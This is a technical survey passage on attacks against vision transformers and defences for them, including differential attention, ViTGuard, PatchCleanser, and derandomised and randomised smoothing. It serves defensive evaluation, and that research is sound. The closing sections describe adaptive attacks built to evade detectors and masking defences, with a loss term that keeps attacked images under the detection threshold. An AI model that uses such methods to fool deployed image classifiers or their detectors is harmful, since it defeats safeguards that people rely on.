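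### Subtracting one attention map from another

Differential attention was designed to make models ignore irrelevant context. Each head computes two sets of attention weights, $A_1$ and $A_2$, and subtracts a multiple of the second from the first:

$$\mathrm{output}=(A_1-\lambda A_2)V$$

If both maps put some weight on an irrelevant patch, the subtraction cancels part of that weight. But Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* that the subtraction can amplify an attacker's noise.

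Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of the two maps with respect to the image, and $\theta$ the angle between them. Then

$$\|g_1-\lambda g_2\|^2=\|g_1\|^2+\lambda^2\|g_2\|^2-2\lambda\|g_1\|\|g_2\|\cos\theta$$

With $\lambda=0.8$ and gradients of equal length, the combined gradient is 0.2 times as long as $g_1$ if the two point the same way, and 1.8 times as long if they point in opposite directions. Takahashi and colleagues argue that training favours opposite directions, because the subtraction sharpens attention most when one map rises where the other falls. They found many such conflicts in trained models, especially in the first layer of DiffCLIP. (DiffCLIP is a version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, in which differential attention replaces the standard kind.)

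The difference between the maps can also be negative. If an object gets a weight of 0.1 in the first map and 0.9 in the second, its net weight is −0.62, and the model subtracts the object's content. Standard attention weights never fall below zero, so negative weights give an attacker an option that doesn't exist against an ordinary transformer.

Unusually, Takahashi and colleagues tested the same models against both noise and patches, optimising both with PGD on the output loss. This table shows the percentage of predictions that each attack changed for a four-layer transformer on Tiny ImageNet.

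| Attack | Standard attention | Differential attention |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, 0.5/255 | 18.7 | 23.6 |
| Noise, 1/255 | 23.1 | 28.2 |
| Noise, 2/255 | 38.6 | 38.7 |
| Noise, 4/255 | 64.9 | 63.2 |
| 2×2 patch | 15.0 | 18.3 |
| 4×4 patch | 40.7 | 45.6 |
| 8×8 patch | 61.4 | 64.7 |

Differential attention was about five points weaker than standard attention under the faintest noise and three to five points weaker under patches. The two were close at the larger noise limits. DiffCLIP was clearly weaker than CLIP on COCO photos under both attacks, but the difference on ImageNet was small.

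Attack success rose and then fell as the subtraction got stronger. In a one-layer model trained on CIFAR-10, noise of 1/255 succeeded on 40.7% of images when $\lambda$ started training at 0.5, 85.0% when it started at 0.8, and 41.6% at 0.95. The formula alone would predict a steady rise for opposed gradients. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that very strong subtraction cancels too much.

Adding layers also made the CIFAR models more resistant to noise of 1/255, and with enough layers the differential version did better than the standard one. This advantage disappeared at 4/255. The paper's theoretical explanation is that each layer multiplies the size of a disturbance by some average factor, and that differential attention overtakes standard attention at a certain depth. But if both averages stay constant as layers are added, the model with the smaller factor has the smaller bound on the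 disturbance at every depth. A crossover requires the averages to change with depth, so the case for it depends on the experiments. On Tiny ImageNet, four layers weren't enough to produce a crossover at 1/255.

None of these tests included an attention objective. An attacker could try to raise the patch's net weight by increasing its scores in the first map and lowering them in the second.

### Finding a suspicious patch and masking it

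Another approach uses attention to find the attacker's patch, without changing the attention formula. Sun and colleagues describe one such method, ARMRO, by Liu and colleagues. It relies on the observation that adversarial patches tend to become active in a transformer's middle layers. The defender looks there for patches with unusually high attention and masks them in the input.

Masking the most attended patches works only if the attack is concentrated in one place. If noise covers all 196 patches and the defender masks the four with the most attention, the other 192 contain about 98% of the altered pixels. In the plots by Fu and colleagues, PGD noise barely shifted DeiT-S's attention, so the most attended patches may well be the ones the model needs to recognise the object. Masking them could then reduce accuracy without removing much noise.

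Sun and colleagues' own method, ViTGuard, avoids this problem by looking for inconsistencies across the image:

1. Hide some of the image's patches at random, and have a masked autoencoder, a transformer trained to fill in missing patches, rebuild them from the rest.
2. Run the classifier on both the original and the rebuilt image.
3. Take the attention weights and the class token's vector from a chosen layer in each run.
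4. Calculate the ℓ2 distance between the two sets of attention weights, and between the two class-token vectors.
5. Raise an alarm if a distance exceeds its threshold.

This procedure doesn't depend on where the change is, so it can respond to noise as well as patches. Sun and colleagues tested it on three sets of small images with nine attacks: four white-box noise attacks, three transfer attacks, Patch-Fool and Attention-Fool. They report that the better of the two detectors separates attacked from ordinary images almost perfectly. Both patch attacks use attention objectives, so the tests don't include a plain patch attack.

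An alarm doesn't recover the right answer, and the thresholds allow 1% or 5% of ordinary images to trigger a false one. If one image in 1,000 is adversarial, a 1% false-alarm rate produces about ten false alarms for every attack the detector could catch.

### A patch certificate by counting votes

Detection results apply only to the attacks researchers tried, whereas a certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated budget changes the prediction on a given image. In derandomised smoothing, which two groups have adapted to vision transformers, the model classifies many small parts of the image separately, and a majority vote decides the prediction. Transformers suit this method well because they can leave out the tokens for the rest of the image.

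For example, a model might classify an image ten columns wide from strips two columns wide. One strip starts at each column, wrapping around at the edge, so there are ten strips and ten votes. Nine strips might vote for "dog" and one for "cat".

1. The defender assumes that a patch is at most two columns wide.
2. Wherever it lies, it touches exactly three strips. A patch on columns 4 and 5, for example, touches the strips that start at columns 3, 4 and 5.
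3. The other seven strips contain no altered pixels, so their votes stay the same.
4. In the worst case, all three affected strips had voted for "dog" and now vote for "cat".
5. The result is then six votes to four, and "dog" still wins.

The image therefore has a certificate. If the clean vote had been eight to two, the worst case would be a tie at five each, and the proof would fail unless a fixed rule broke ties in favour of "dog". In general, a patch of width $m$ can touch $\Delta=m+b-1$ strips of width $b$. Each changed vote can take one from the leader and give one to the runner-up, so the leader needs a margin of more than $2\Delta$:

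$$n_1-n_2>2\Delta$$

For a 224-pixel image with strips 19 pixels wide, a 16-pixel patch touches 34 strips, so the winning class must lead by more than 68 of the 224 votes.

The proof does not depend on whether the attacker maximises the output loss, attention weights or attention scores, because steps 3 to 5 allow the affected strips to vote in any way. The 16×16 patches that Lovisotto and colleagues use are therefore within the budget. The patch can attract all the attention in the strips that contain it, but the other strips contain no altered tokens.

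The proof also shows why the guarantee covers only patches. Whole-image noise touches all ten strips in the example, so the leader would need a margin of more than 20, which is impossible with only ten votes. The model might still resist some noise, but the certificate doesn't show whether it will.

### Double masking

Defences that vote on small pieces of an image lose accuracy because each vote uses little of the image. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, report that the best earlier certified defences reached about 55% clean accuracy on ImageNet. Their method hides a small part of the image at a time and works with any classifier.

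The defender first prepares a set of masks such that at least one covers the whole patch wherever it is. For a 32×32 patch in a 224×224 image, 64×64 masks placed 33 pixels apart are enough, which gives six positions in each direction and 36 masks. The algorithm then has two rounds:

1. Apply each mask separately and classify the results. If all the predictions agree, return that class.
2. If they disagree, take each mask whose prediction differs from the majority and add every second mask to it in turn. If all the predictions for one of these masks agree with its first-round prediction, return that class.
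3. If no mask passes this test, return the first round's majority class.

To certify a clean image, the defender checks that the classifier is right under every pair of masks. Suppose it is, and an attacker then adds a patch. Some mask $m^*$ covers the patch completely. With $m^*$ applied, the attacked image is identical to the clean image under the same mask, so the classifier is right whatever second mask is added. A mask that gives a wrong prediction can't pass the second round, because adding $m^*$ corrects the prediction. If the majority prediction is right, every mask that disagrees with it fails, and the algorithm returns the majority prediction. If the majority is wrong, $m^*$ disagrees with it and passes the second round, so the algorithm returns the right class.

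Each certificate requires the classifier to label 666 masked versions of the image correctly (36 with a single mask and 630 with a pair). For a patch covering 2% of the image, Xiang and colleagues report 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet and certificates for 62.1% of images. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) calls the second figure a lower bound on accuracy under patch attack. Accuracy measured with any real attack is an upper bound on the same quantity, so the true value lies between the two.

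Later methods narrow the gap between clean and guaranteed accuracy. *CertMask* (2025) reports 84.5% clean and 75.5% guaranteed accuracy for a vision transformer against a patch covering 2% of the image, compared with 82.4% and 64.9% for the best earlier transformer-based method it cites.

How the classifier is trained can matter more than the masking method. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied the original PatchCleanser to small images of traffic signs, where a mask can easily hide the symbol that identifies the sign. PatchCleanser certified 1.7% of images with one convolutional network and 4.8% with another. Training the networks on masked images raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%. Accuracy under real patches was 80.9% and 85.7%, but the attacker had optimised those patches against the undefended model, so accuracy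 under a stronger attack could be much closer to the certified figures.

*PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the method to images with several labels, notes that the masks depend on an upper estimate of the patch's size. If the patch is larger than that, it may not fit under any mask. In the example above, a 40-pixel patch that starts 30 pixels inside a mask would extend six pixels past it, and no other mask would cover the whole patch. Patch-Fool can also scatter four 16×16 patches across the image. Their total area equals that of one 32×32 patch, but a single mask can't cover them all. Xiang and colleagues analyse the case of several patches separately, with a different set of masks.

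The masks also have to remove the patch before its influence spreads. *PatchCURE* (2023) applies double masking to images and to feature maps inside a network. In a standard vision transformer, every token can contain information from the patch after one layer of self-attention, so masking a few tokens after that layer would no longer remove the attack.

### Certificates for noise

Randomised smoothing provides the corresponding guarantee for small changes over the whole image. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the image, classifies them all and returns the most common class. If that class has a probability $p$ of more than one half, no change with an ℓ2 length below

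$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 50% gives 0 and 90% gives 1.28. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, the radius $R$ is 0.64. In practice the defender estimates $p$ from a sample and uses a cautious lower value, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

A change of length 0.64 alters each value by about 0.4 of a grey level if it is spread evenly over a 224×224 image, or by about six grey levels if it is concentrated in one 16×16 patch. The certificate covers every change of that length, including noise that an attacker aims at attention scores or a heat map. It doesn't cover a patch with unrestricted pixel values, because that change can reach a length of 27.7.

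A patch-certified model and a noise-certified model run side by side can work as a detector, but they don't give one answer that is safe against both attacks. On a patched image, the first may be right and the second wrong, and the user can't tell which attack has taken place. If both certificates hold for an image, though, an attack within either budget leaves at least one model correct, so any answer both models give must be right. The defender can raise an alarm whenever they disagree. The drawback, which Xiang and colleagues point out for detection in general, is that an attacker can force alarms at will and prevent the system from giving an answer.

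*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports what it describes as the first real patch attacks on certified detectors. For three masking-based methods, the gap between the share of images with a guarantee and the share that survived the attack was smaller on ImageNet than on traffic signs. Such a test also helps check the code, because a successful attack on a certified image would reveal a mistake in the proof or its implementation.

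### Hidden gradients and adaptive attacks

Defences without a certificate can look strong because the attack stops making progress. Smoothed Attention divides the attention scores by a number above 1. Dividing them by 0.1 instead would make attention extremely sharp. For a query with scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three ordinary tokens and 0 for the patch, the slope of the patch's attention weight would fall from 0.076 to about 0.00000002, so an attack that follows the gradient through the weights would get almost no signal.

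The model has nevertheless become easier to fool, because the patch now needs a score of only 2.5, rather than about 6, to take nearly all the attention weight. An attack on the attention scores could find this weakness, but an attack on the attention weights would make the model look safe.

A defence can also change the image to hide the attack's direction. Gu and colleagues found that moving a finished patch by a single pixel cut its success rate on DeiT-S from 61.5% to 0.27%. Shifting each image by a pixel before classifying it would therefore probably stop most finished patches, but an attacker who knows the shift can optimise a new patch for it. When Gu and colleagues optimised a patch for a random position that needn't line up with the token grid, it succeeded 47.9% of the time. If the defence uses a random shift, the attacker can optimise one patch over many shifts, which is harder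 than reusing the old patch but a far more informative test of the defence.

An adaptive attack has to account for each part of the defence:

- Calculate the gradient through the whole defended system, including its temperature, key lengths or second attention map. A patch made on the original model tests only transfer.
- Where the defence makes a yes-or-no or random choice, such as which patches to mask, use the same approximation or averaging that defeats image-cleaning defences. Run the real defence to decide whether the attack succeeded.
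- Try both the output loss and the attention scores as objectives, because either can stall when the other doesn't.
- Add a gradient-free attack, and check that a very large budget breaks the model.

A detector or a masking defence also needs its own term in the objective. If $D$ is the distance that the detector measures and $\tau$ its threshold, the attacker can maximise

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}-\lambda\max(0,\,D-\tau)$$

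The second term is zero while the image stays below the threshold. For ARMRO, $D$ would be the patch's attention in the layers that the defender inspects. The attacker would then want a patch that causes errors through its values while receiving little attention, which is the reverse of Attention-Fool's aim. An attack succeeds only if the model is wrong and the detector doesn't flag the image.

Sun and colleagues ran an adaptive attack on ViTGuard and report that the detectors withstood it. In their main tests, the attacker ignored the detectors. The published tests of Smoothed Attention and QUEST use standard output-loss attacks, and the strongest used on QUEST was AutoAttack. These attacks follow gradients through both defences, which are differentiable, but no test has used an attack that targets their attention scores.

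### Defences by attack family

In this table, "untested" means that the studies discussed here report no result for that combination.

| Defence | Noise, output loss | Noise, attention objective | Patch, output loss | Patch, attention objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed Attention | Untested | Untested | More robust, shown only in a chart | Untested |
| QUEST | 0.7 to 2.8 points better under AutoAttack | Untested | Untested | Untested |
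| Differential attention | Weaker at small budgets in shallow models | Untested | Mostly weaker | Untested |
| Masking high-attention patches (ARMRO) | Untested, no single patch to remove | Untested, same problem | Built for patches | Used as a baseline by Sun and colleagues |
| ViTGuard | Detects it | Untested | Untested | Detects it |
| Derandomised smoothing, double masking | No guarantee | No guarantee | Guaranteed on certified images, up to the stated size | Same guarantee |
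| Randomised smoothing | Guaranteed up to the ℓ2 radius | Same guarantee | Only if the change is within the radius | Only if the change is within the radius |
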